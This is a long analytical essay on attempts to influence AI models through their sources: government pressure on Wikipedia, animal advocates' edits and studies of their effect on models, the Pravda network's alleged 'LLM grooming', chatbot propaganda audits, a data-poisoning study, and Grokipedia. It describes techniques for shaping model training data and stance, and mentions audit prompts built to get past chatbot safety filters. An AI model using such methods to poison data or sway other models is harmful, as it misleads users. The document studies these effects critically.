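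Editors had written a separate article about the lawsuit. Judges hearing the Foundation's appeal objected to that article's account of the case, and in October 2024 they ordered the Foundation to take it down. The Foundation removed the page worldwide. By mid-November the court had issued summonses for the editors, and more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter to the Foundation about the case, as The Signpost (2024) reported.

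In April 2025, India's Supreme Court set aside a new High Court order to delete the passages that ANI considered defamatory from Wikipedia's article on the agency, because the order was worded too broadly. In May it set aside the order to remove the page about the lawsuit, saying that courts should not readily tell the media to delete material. The page returned, but the defamation suit has continued.

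The Indian judges got results because their orders were binding and the Foundation risked losing its readers in a very large country. American officials could not apply that kind of pressure, or at least had not tried. US law shields websites from most liability for what their users write, and the First Amendment limits what officials can demand. Comer and Mace did ask for information about editors' identities, much the same kind that the Delhi judge had ordered the Foundation to disclose.

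### Effects on articles, rules and models

A dispute in summer 2026 showed that the US government has little control over the wording of a Wikipedia article. On August 27, President Trump ordered that Lake Ontario be renamed "Lake America". His supporters tried repeatedly to rename the Wikipedia article, but most people in the discussion wanted only to mention the order, according to Gizmodo (2026). The article kept its title, and editors described the order in a section on the lake's name.

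Commercial map services were more accommodating. Google Maps had adopted the new name by August 30, according to Axios' *Google Maps switches to "Lake America"* (2026), and Google said that it follows official government sources. Apple held out for a few days. It then made the change for American users after Trump contacted the company directly, according to OPB's *Apple changes Lake Ontario name to 'Lake America' for US users* (2026). An unnamed official told Politico that "Wikipedia is going to change as well". White (2026) quotes an editor who compared this belief to a small child's faith in Santa Claus. Nobody on Wikipedia has the authority to agree to such a change on its behalf, whereas Apple's executives can take a call from the president and decide.

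None of the American letters is known to have changed an article, a source rating or a rule on English Wikipedia. The Arbitration Committee's restrictions on editing about Israel and Palestine predated the letters, and editors rejected or ignored Sanger's main proposals. Pressure in India made one whole page unavailable to readers from October 2024 to May 2025.

Self-censorship would be harder to see, because an editor who fears that Congress or a court will learn her name may stop writing about Gaza or ANI without deleting anything. Wikipedia's edit histories are public, so a researcher could check whether experienced editors left these subjects after August 2024 in India or August 2025 in the United States more often than they left similar subjects that drew no official attention.

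No one has shown that the pressure in either country changed what any AI model tells its users. An effect would probably be easiest to find in the case of the missing Indian page. A snapshot of Wikipedia taken while the page was down would lack it, and a chatbot searching Wikipedia in those months would not have found it. Even then the effect may be very small, because newspapers covered the lawsuit widely, and more so after the court tried to remove the page.

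## Animal advocates who edited Wikipedia and what models learned

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians edit Wikipedia as ordinary volunteers, with no power to subpoena or block anyone. Brazilek and colleagues looked for the effect of the group's edits on language models. They applied three tests to its 125 edits on 115 pages and concluded that such a campaign "measurably shapes" how models handle its topics. Their evidence supports only a narrower claim, about how well a small model predicts text.

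A typical edit reports that a supermarket has promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027, or that activists have criticised a development bank for financing intensive farming. The study hides most names, but *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists McDonald's, the US senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank among the subjects.

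### Where advocacy becomes manipulation

Brazilek and colleagues write that the edits are factual, follow Wikipedia's policies and have survived review by other editors. They also write that the volunteers "deliberately foreground animal welfare" in articles on other subjects. One commenter on LessWrong objected that Wikipedia should describe its subjects neutrally and is not a propaganda tool. Another cited the rule against "meatpuppetry", which forbids recruiting people to influence decisions on the site. A third replied that the rule covers recruiting people to sway a dispute or a vote, and that anyone may invite new editors to work on a subject.

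The wording of the rule, as quoted in that discussion, supports the third commenter. Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* reads the policy on canvassing more strictly, as banning any off-site coordination of edits. But the banned editor in its example had also encouraged others to game a restriction on inexperienced accounts, so the case doesn't show that coordination alone breaks the policy.

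Coordinated groups attract scrutiny even when their cause is respectable. In 2022 the Arbitration Committee dealt with off-site coordination among members of the skeptic movement, as JPxG reported in *Skeptics given heavenly judgement, whirlwind of Discord drama begins to spin* (2022). According to Wikipedia's page on single-purpose accounts, the committee expects editors with strong views on a topic to "contribute neutrally instead of following their own agenda". A group that exists to promote one cause will always be close to violating that expectation.

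An accurate edit can still mislead readers by giving a subject more space than it deserves, and so can leaving accurate material out. One commenter gave the example of Assured Food Standards, the body behind Britain's Red Tractor label, whose Wikipedia article documents animal abuse on certified farms. Without those cases, the article would make the label look better than it should. Under Wikipedia's due weight policy, the space given to such material is meant to reflect the balance of coverage in published sources, but the study did not compare the 125 edits with that balance.

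Other editors can see these changes, check the sources and delete the text, which is the clearest difference from manipulation. Someone who plants a false claim on a forgotten website depends on nobody checking it. For harder cases, a reasonable test is whether the edit would belong in the article if no AI model ever read it.

### Tracing a prediction back to a document

Data attribution means estimating which training documents most affected a model's output. The direct way is to train the model twice, with and without a document, and compare the results. This takes far too much computation for a large model, so attribution methods estimate the difference without retraining.

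They start from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. To train on a document, the algorithm moves the parameters a small step against the document's gradient. The loss on a question then changes by about −η(g_d · g_q), where η is the step size, g_d is the document's gradient and g_q is the question's. The dot product g_d · g_q multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. When it is positive, training on the document also makes the question's text easier to predict.

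Suppose a model has two parameters and the question's gradient is (4, 3). A document with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 24 with the question's gradient, and a document with gradient (4, −3) has a dot product of 7. Each gradient has length 5, so we divide both dot products by 5 × 5 = 25. This gives similarities of 0.96 and 0.28, so the first document ranks higher.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced TrackStar, which does this at scale, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They used it to search 365 million passages for those that most influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar gives less weight to parameters that react strongly to almost any text, and compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers.

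TrackStar can rank a passage highly even if the passage doesn't state the fact. When the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, the top passage was about an orchestra in Amsterdam. Chang and colleagues also took a single training step on each of the top passages and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The average gain was 0.90 points for TrackStar's choices and 0.52 for sentences that stated the fact.

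TrackStar compares gradients only at the end of training, although the parameters change throughout the run. MAGIC instead works backwards through the whole run. Each document i gets a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the document is present and 0 if it is removed, and f(w) is the model's loss on a question after training. Removing document i should change that loss by about −∂f/∂wᵢ.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested this in *MAGIC* (2025) by removing random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and training it again. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Each prediction applies to one model, trained from a fixed starting point with the documents in a fixed order. MAGIC also requires a lot of computation. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues explain in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*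 (2026) that it needs a separate backward pass through the entire training run for every prediction. That is manageable for a few hundred documents, but nobody outside a large company could do it for the pretraining of a commercial chatbot.

### The three tests

Brazilek and colleagues wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a restaurant's chicken welfare policy is, and 90 general questions about other aspects of the same companies and people. If the edits matter only for their own topic, they should rank highly for the welfare questions and at chance for the general ones.

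For TrackStar, the team paired 36 welfare sections with 36 other sections from the same articles and computed the gradients on Llama 3.1 8B. Welfare sections filled 68% of the top five places for welfare questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For general questions they filled 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

For MAGIC, the team continued pretraining a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 236 texts, half of them the group's edits and half random pieces of Wikipedia. They repeated this with five random orders of the documents. In every run, the ten most influential texts for the welfare questions were all the group's edits. For the general questions, four to six of the top ten were the group's edits.

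In the third test, one copy of Llama 3.2 1B trained on the 118 usable edits and another on the 118 random pieces. The team then compared how well each copy predicted both kinds of text, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = exp(loss)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

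| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random Wikipedia text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper's headline figure is a 32% improvement, from 12.4 for the model trained on unrelated text to 8.4. The improvement over the original model, which scored 11.9, is 29%. The typical probability of the correct token rose from about 8% to about 12%.

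### What the tests leave open

The abstract describes the welfare text in this last test as "held-out", meaning the model had not trained on it. But according to the method section, one model trained on all 118 welfare sections, and the team then measured how well both models predicted "both text sets". The results section likewise says each model improved on "its own training content". Unless the team set some text aside without mentioning it, the test measured how well a model predicted passages it had just trained on, and training would improve that for almost any text.

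The comparison texts are a larger problem for both MAGIC and the perplexity test. Random Wikipedia passages can be about anything, so they are likely to have little bearing on a question about hens. The team considered using the pre-edit versions of the same articles, but decided against it because the shared subjects would weaken "the separation between conditions". That choice made a clear result more likely but also less informative, since a press release from an egg producer might have ranked just as highly as the group's edits. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that future work should compare the edits with welfare text from other writers.

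The TrackStar test has better controls, since both sections in each pair come from the same article. But the welfare sections share words such as "cage-free" with the welfare questions, so a simple keyword search might have produced the same ranking. The test also only estimated how training on 72 sections supplied by the researchers would affect Llama 3.1, so it did not show that the model had learned anything from the edits.

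The published examples of the questions are bare questions or search phrases, such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs", and the paper mentions no answers to them. The loss therefore seems to measure how well a model predicts the wording of a question, rather than how it would answer.

MAGIC also found that the edits helped slightly more than the random text on the general questions, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five runs. The effect was 6 to 30 times smaller than on the welfare questions, but the paper's statement that there was "no effect on unrelated queries" is still too strong. A small effect is unsurprising, because the edits name the companies and the random text mostly doesn't.

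Among the edits, those with specific commitments, critics and dates tended to rank highest, and brief statements of a politician's position ranked lowest. This finding does not depend on the random text. It might be useful to advocates, or it might reflect the choice of questions, since eight of the ten welfare questions printed in the paper are about restaurants or supermarkets and only one is about a politician.

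To check MAGIC, the team removed five groups of documents in each run and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. The predicted and real effects had the same order in all ten runs, five for each set of questions. The paper gives the probability of a chance match as less than 10⁻²³ per run. Five items have only 120 possible orders, so if each run compared five groups, the correct figure is 1 in 120. Ten matches are still good evidence that MAGIC worked on this small training set.

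One of the researchers belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, which also supplied the editing records. The paper discloses this and states that it does not advocate any particular editorial content, though it recommends such editing to advocates. Its conclusions consistently go further than its measurements, in the direction that would suit the group, though none of this makes the measurements wrong.

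### Vocabulary and stance

A model can become better at predicting text about caged hens without becoming more supportive of their welfare. Training on a lot of such text should lower its perplexity on both "the cages are cruel" and "the cages are not cruel".

The study's lead researcher has since made this criticism herself. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) first used perplexity to compare pairs of passages that differed in one feature of style, such as moral vocabulary, and two features seemed to have strong effects. The effects almost vanished when they rewrote the pairs so that both passages used nearly the same words about animals, and they concluded that the model had been learning vocabulary. MAGIC gave unstable results on such pairs, and they attribute its earlier success to the contrast between whole topics.

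They then built a better test of 50 questions. Each question has two answers that share nearly all their animal-related words but reach different conclusions. The score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the other answer, so a positive score favors the pro-welfare answer. Before any extra training, Llama 3.2 1B had a positive score on 48 of the 50 questions and an average score of 0.77.

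Training on 100 short passages with moral vocabulary raised the score to 0.89. Training on matching passages in procedural language, with "protocol" in place of "moral duty", lowered it to about 0.72. Hedged wording also led to lower scores than plain assertion. The effects mostly went in the same direction on Mistral 7B, a larger model, though several were weaker.

This complicates the claim about Wikipedia, because its neutrality policy pushes editors towards the procedural version. If the result carried over to Wikipedia, edits that follow the policy could teach a model facts about hens while leaving its stance unchanged or slightly weaker. However, the researchers did not train a model on passages about another subject, so the drop may come from training on any 100 short texts. The pro-welfare answers also tended to use more direct sentences, so training on assertive text could have shifted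 the model towards them because of their style.

Brazilek and Dunn advise people whose animal-welfare writing may end up in training data to assert a position and to use words such as "cruelty". They count Wikipedia edits among the writing that models learn from. An advocate who followed this advice in a Wikipedia article would break the site's neutrality policy to influence an AI model, which would be manipulation rather than advocacy.

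### How much a larger model would dilute the edits

Commercial models train on far more text than these experiments used, so 125 edits might disappear in it. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the dilution is only two to five times, when the raw amount of data would suggest 15 to 30. They assume that a document's influence is proportional to the number of times the model reads it, divided by the total number of tokens. A large commercial model trains on 15 trillion tokens, gives Wikipedia three times its natural weight and reads it in three passes. They compare this with a small model that read Wikipedia once among 1 trillion tokens:

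15 / (3 × 3 × 1) ≈ 1.7

The result, 1.7, is outside the paper's own range of two to five, and the paper does not explain the difference. The inputs are also doubtful. Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* model card lists up to 9 trillion pretraining tokens for the small model. Replacing 1 with 9 in the calculation gives 0.19, which would mean that the bigger corpus makes the edits more influential. The two factors of three probably overlap as well, since extra weight usually comes from extra passes, and Olmo 3 had neither.

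A more basic error is that the calculation compares one model's pretraining with another's, although the measured effects came from continued pretraining in which the edits were half of the documents. If each of the 118 edits is 300 tokens long, together they contain 35,400 tokens, or about 320,000 over nine readings. That is roughly 1 in 47 million of the 15 trillion training tokens, compared with 1 in 2 in the experiment, so the share is more than 20 million times smaller. The effect may not shrink as much where an edit fills a data void, as an edit about one supermarket's eggs might, but we can't estimate from the experiments how much would remain.

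Brazilek and colleagues offer other reasons to expect a lasting effect, none of which they tested:

- News reports and press releases repeat the same facts, so the edits are part of a larger body of similar text. This makes it more likely that a model learns about the broken promise on eggs, but less likely that the edits are the reason.
- Larger models memorise more of their training text. The paper cites research for this, but memorising a sentence is not the same as adopting an attitude.
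- The edits sit inside articles about well-known companies, which might strengthen the association. The experiments used the edited passages without the articles around them, and a famous company also has a great deal of other text written about it.

The paper also claims that the edits have "already shaped" the largest commercial models. It does not date the edits, so some may be too recent to appear in a given model's pretraining data, which for Llama 3.2 ends in December 2023. Brazilek and Dunn are more careful about their own results, calling it "an open question" whether such effects carry over to pretraining on trillions of tokens. None of the three tests covered retrieval.

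### An experiment that could show a change in values

A test of values would have to examine models' answers on subjects the edits never mention. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) provide a possible measure in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. Their benchmark, ANIMA, had 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and urban planning, and another language model graded the answers on how well they took animals into account.

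Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents designed to instil compassion for animals, and the model scored 77%. A version trained on compassionate question-and-answer pairs scored 40%, though on far less text. After the researchers gave both versions 5,000 examples of ordinary post-training, both scored about 52%. If thousands of purpose-written documents lose their advantage so quickly, 125 sober encyclopedia edits seem unlikely to change a commercial model's values, though they could well teach it facts.

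In a direct experiment, researchers would train several copies of a small model on the same large mixture of ordinary text. Each copy's training data would also include one of three versions of the 115 articles: the text before the edits, the text after them, or a version with welfare passages of similar length that another writer drew from the same sources. All copies would get the same post-training. Judges would then compare their full answers without knowing which copy produced which answer.

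If only the copies with added welfare text know that a chain missed its deadline on eggs, they learned that fact from the text. If they describe the chain more critically in general, that would be a change in valence. If they give different advice about fishing, pest control or pets, which the articles don't discuss, that would be evidence that their values changed. The second and third versions both contain welfare material, so any difference between them would come from the way the group writes.

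A cheaper test could use models that already exist. Olmo 3 was trained on a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, so researchers could sort the group's edits into those made before and after that month, then ask the model about the companies in each set. Other websites may have carried the later facts, which would make the comparison less reliable. A clear difference between the model's answers about the two sets would still be the first evidence that these edits reached a model through its normal training.

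## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect on chatbots

Unlike the animal advocates, who edited a site where anyone could check or delete their work, the Pravda network publishes thousands of articles a day on its own websites, where outsiders can't correct anything. Researchers and journalists often treat it as the leading example of a campaign aimed at AI. They disagree about whether it works, because audits have found chatbots repeating its claims, or similar ones from other pro-Kremlin sources, in between 5% and about 70% of answers.

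### A network that copies other people's news

The Pravda network, whose name means "truth" in Russian, publishes only copied material. Its operators use software to copy items from Russian state outlets such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, and to translate them for sites aimed at particular countries, languages, organisations and leaders. One site is about NATO and another about the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign influence operations, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. DFRLab, part of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, and the Finnish company CheckFirst found technical traces linking the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea (*Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide*, 2025).

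The widely reported figure of 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024 is an estimate from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. The group picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in early 2025. It multiplied the average, 213.4 articles, by 97 and scaled the result up to a year. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The group thinks its estimate is too low because the sample did not include the site about the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

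The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, put the network's 2024 output at about 6,000 articles a day, according to the website Pulse Z. That would be 2.2 million for the year. By May 2025 the network was publishing up to 23,000 a day. The same article often appears on several sites, so the number of different texts is smaller than these totals.

### Why researchers think machines are the audience

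The American Sunlight Project introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that language models will absorb and repeat it. Its main evidence that the Pravda network does this is that the sites are hard for people to use. They have no search function, the formatting is poor, and scrolling often fails. The network also has a small following. According to project figures quoted by Re: Russia, its 67 Telegram channels average 43 subscribers and its X accounts average 23 followers.

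In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russia's version of events could "actually change worldwide AI". This much-quoted remark shows that somebody in Moscow had the idea, but not that the network's operators share it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) also point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Russian campaigns tend to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

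A site's poor construction and lack of readers may only reflect a low budget. The American Sunlight Project also offers two other motives, which could apply alongside grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites pick up their stories, or to make people believe a claim by repeatedly exposing them to it in different places. The project also cites timing as evidence of grooming, dating the network to February 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. But a footnote in its report puts the founding in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Grooming is a plausible motive for at least the later expansion, though nobody has produced an instruction or document from the operators confirming it.

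### Links from Wikipedia

The network's stories can also reach models through Wikipedia, a source that developers trust. In March 2025, the two organisations that had traced the network to TigerWeb found 1,907 links to it on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian had 580 and English had 133.

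If a Wikipedia editor rewrites a claim from a Pravda site in an article, a developer could remove every Pravda page from the training data and still train a model on the claim. A link alone has much less effect, because training on an article doesn't include the text of the pages it links to.

CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* describes the network as succeeding in "polluting" Wikipedia, which overstates the evidence. The count covers links, not false claims. Most of the links led to an older Crimean news site, which the researchers regard as the network's first version. On Russian Wikipedia, editors mainly cited the sites for biographies and regional politics. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, they often cited them to document Russian military losses, information the Kremlin would have little reason to plant. DFRLab interprets the busiest months for links as a sign of strategy, but editors looking for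 any online source on a local event would produce much the same pattern.

### What each audit asked and counted

The most quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In its report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues then ran their own audit for Harvard's Misinformation Review and found a much lower rate.

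Three later audits cover models from 2026. One, by the British think tank Demos, examines claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda body that the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded; InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on it. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit, published another in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The largest appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, and Greene and Shapiro, who conducted it, summarize it in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

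| Audit | Systems tested | Where the questions came from | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false stories that the network spread | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 yes-or-no questions, 10 of them on obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | 5 models | Claims from Prigozhin's foundation | About 17% |
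| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 5 models | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

The figures in the last column measure different things. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model named the Russian source and warned that nobody had confirmed the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. Those answers make up about 20% of all Claude's answers about contested or false claims and 34% of Mistral's, which is close to NewsGuard's figure. Demos found that another 31% of answers used the foundation's claims without mentioning where they came from, and that 52% refuted them.

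In NewsGuard's test, the chatbots debunked the story in 48.2% of cases and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. This breakdown is hard to reconcile with Alyukov and colleagues' accusation that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or its scoring rules, which is a serious problem because nobody else can check the 33%.

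### How the questions produce the rate

Suppose that a share *n* of an audit's questions concern narrow claims that reliable outlets have not covered. A chatbot repeats falsehoods at rate *p* on those questions and at rate *q* on the rest. The audit will then report:

rate = *n* × *p* + (1 − *n*) × *q*

If *p* is 35% and *q* is 2%, an audit of the same chatbot will give 35% when all the questions are narrow and 5.3% when a tenth of them are.

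The Harvard audit shows how strongly the subject of a question affects which sources a chatbot uses. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Three of the questions were general, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to the Pravda network. Five questions came from NewsGuard, and 14 of the 160 answers to them linked to the network. The other five copied details found only in the network's own stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers to them linked to the network.

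But obscure subjects cannot explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Ten of the 13 Harvard questions were obscure, and even if all 21 answers that supported disinformation came from those ten, their rate would be only 6.6%. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the rest. The Harvard researchers asked neutral questions, and they write that NewsGuard designed its prompts to get past the chatbots' safety filters. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and found that questions slanted in Russia's favour drew more citations of Russian state sources. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the Harvard team did not.

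Greene and Shapiro tried to avoid having people choose the questions. Their software generated 6,000 questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Less than 10% of the answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the share was even lower for the questions based on news reports. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

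Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they lacked scale. That can't be quite right, since a small sample makes a rate less certain but not higher. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), the preprint of their study, makes the more convincing criticism that earlier researchers built their questions by opaque methods. If auditors pick stories because they expect chatbots to fail on them, adding more stories of the same kind would only estimate the same high rate more precisely.

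GDI openly looked for such stories. For example, it asked chatbots whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, Russia had not, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report, while Russian state media had announced the capture as a victory. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times it was asked. It stated the capture as fact in some answers and said it had found no evidence in at least one. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

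The low and high figures can therefore both be right. Greene and Shapiro's result is the better guide to what most people see when they ask about the war. GDI's result is a warning about questions that only one side has answered, which new models still handle badly. None of the audits measured how often real users ask such questions.

### Data voids and deliberate flooding

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if LLM grooming had worked, Pravda links should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. The links appeared only in answers about obscure claims, so they attribute the links instead to data voids, where a chatbot's search finds few reliable pages.

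The two explanations, a deliberate campaign and data voids, are compatible. The network's pages can hardly outrank the BBC's on whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine, so even a fairly successful campaign would show its effects mainly in data voids. GDI describes voids as blind spots that adversaries can create as well as exploit. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out deliberate targeting of voids, but think it unlikely because the network copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them. That is a fair argument about intent, but someone who asks a chatbot about laboratories in Armenia can still get a Pravda page as a source, whether or not the operators intended it.

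The Harvard data give a stronger reason to doubt the network's influence. Of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, 28 came from Copilot and six from Grok. Only four used the link to support a false claim, although another ten treated the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports". Gemini never linked to Pravda, yet it gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation. Its errors might come from other websites, from training or from invention, and the audit could not determine which, so a chatbot that repeats a Kremlin claim did not necessarily get it from this network.

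The most direct comparison of sources comes from a NATO-accredited research centre. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews, and counted how often they cited sources that hostile states own or influence. The rate was 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. For Sweden's election that year, the rate in Russian was 20.9%.

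The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Nearly all the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The assistants cited these sources most often on well-documented topics, so data voids do not explain the pattern, and the citation rate did not rise as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues think the way the assistants choose sources in Russian is a more likely cause than a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, so the citations are evidence of exposure to state media rather than of false beliefs. They suggest that RT and TASS, which publish under their own names, reach far more chatbot users than the covert network that copies them.

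### From Common Crawl into a model

All these audits tested finished products, most of which search the web while answering, so they provide little evidence of what the models learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, examines training separately. In November 2024 Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the network. A year later it held roughly 40,000 from the English-language site.

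The chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 cannot have learned much from the network's English pages in Common Crawl, which then had hardly any of them. The chatbots' answers must have come mainly from retrieval, from the outlets that the network copies, or from text that the developers had collected elsewhere. Olmo 3, whose training data includes Common Crawl only up to the end of 2024, would also have missed almost all of the increase in those pages.

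Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly Common Crawl collection, which has about 2 billion pages, they would make up only one page in 50,000. DFRLab writes that this concentration "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russia. That could happen for a claim that nobody else has written about, but it is a guess for the war in general.

Developers may also drop an archived page before training. Removing duplicates, for example, should eliminate many of the Pravda network's pages, because the network reposts the same articles. Some developers exclude the network by name, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did for its multilingual model.

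To test whether a model had learned from archived propaganda, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, without post-training. Its training data ends in December 2023, too early to test for the Pravda articles, so the researchers used text from other Russian operations. They gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 RT article that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had collected that article at least 17 times in 2023.

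They got no such result for Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had collected nearly 10,000 of its pages by the end of 2023. DFRLab concludes that a site in the archive is not necessarily in the training data. The conclusion is correct, but this test doesn't prove it. Meta's filters may have removed the site, or the model may have trained on each of its articles only once or twice, which is rarely enough to memorise a text, and on the RT article many times. Models could complete very few passages even from the widely reprinted Chinese scripts that Waight and colleagues tested.

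If a model can complete an article, that is good evidence that it was trained on the article, but a failure to complete it is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Researchers could now repeat the test with Pravda articles on an open model trained on data collected in 2025.

### Whether only retraining can undo the effect

DFRLab claims that once harmful content is in a model's weights, meaning its internal numbers, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". With retrieval, it says, a developer can simply block the site that published the content.

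In support, it cites *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), which found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a narrow hidden fault in models of several sizes. This result does not support conclusions about political views. The main fault tested was a switch to gibberish, and the models otherwise behaved normally. A model's answers about Ukraine depend on a vast number of documents that contradict one another, and 250 more would have to compete with all of them. The paper also counts against the claim about retraining, because further training on clean text gradually weakened a related fault.

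Other experiments also suggest that later training can change what a model learned earlier. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open models that share a base model but had different further training. They asked each about ten disputed wartime narratives, including Crimea and the killings at Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model adapted for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when the questions were in Russian. The one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. The shared pretraining had clearly not fixed the answers, but the adaptation didn't push them in the direction its makers might have expected. Ordinary post-training also erased the advantage a model had gained from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents on compassion for animals.

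DFRLab is right that only a model retrained without a document is certain to have learned nothing from it. Later training may suppress a false claim in English but not in Russian, or only for the questions the developer thought to test. But most developers only need a chatbot that doesn't present the claim as true.

Even if a model has memorised an article, a chatbot built on it will not necessarily present the article's claims as true. A model can reproduce an RT story and still answer that the laboratories were an invention. DFRLab tested whether the raw model could continue the text, and did not report how a chatbot built on that model answers questions about the laboratories.

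## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia owned by an AI developer

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the Grok chatbot and, since October 27, 2025, has also run Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. The site opened with about 885,000 articles and now has more than six million. Anyone who wants to change Wikipedia has to persuade or outlast its editors, but xAI can change every Grokipedia article by changing the model or its instructions. Other companies' chatbots already cite the site, which gives xAI some influence over their answers.

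### The case for a second encyclopedia

Musk thinks Wikipedia is too liberal, and his main complaint is about its sources. He argues that treating established news outlets as valid sources makes it an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, said on a Lawfare podcast that this dispute over which sources are reputable was one of his reasons for building Grokipedia. A rival with different source ratings might fix what individual edits can't, because ratings affect many articles at once. Wikipedia's free licence also lets a rival start from a copy of its text.

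This argument has some merit even for people who don't share Musk's politics. The journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared the two encyclopedias' articles about himself. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article, but it dwelt on trivial events and included no criticism of his work. He thinks Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and that Wikipedia's editors could learn from this.

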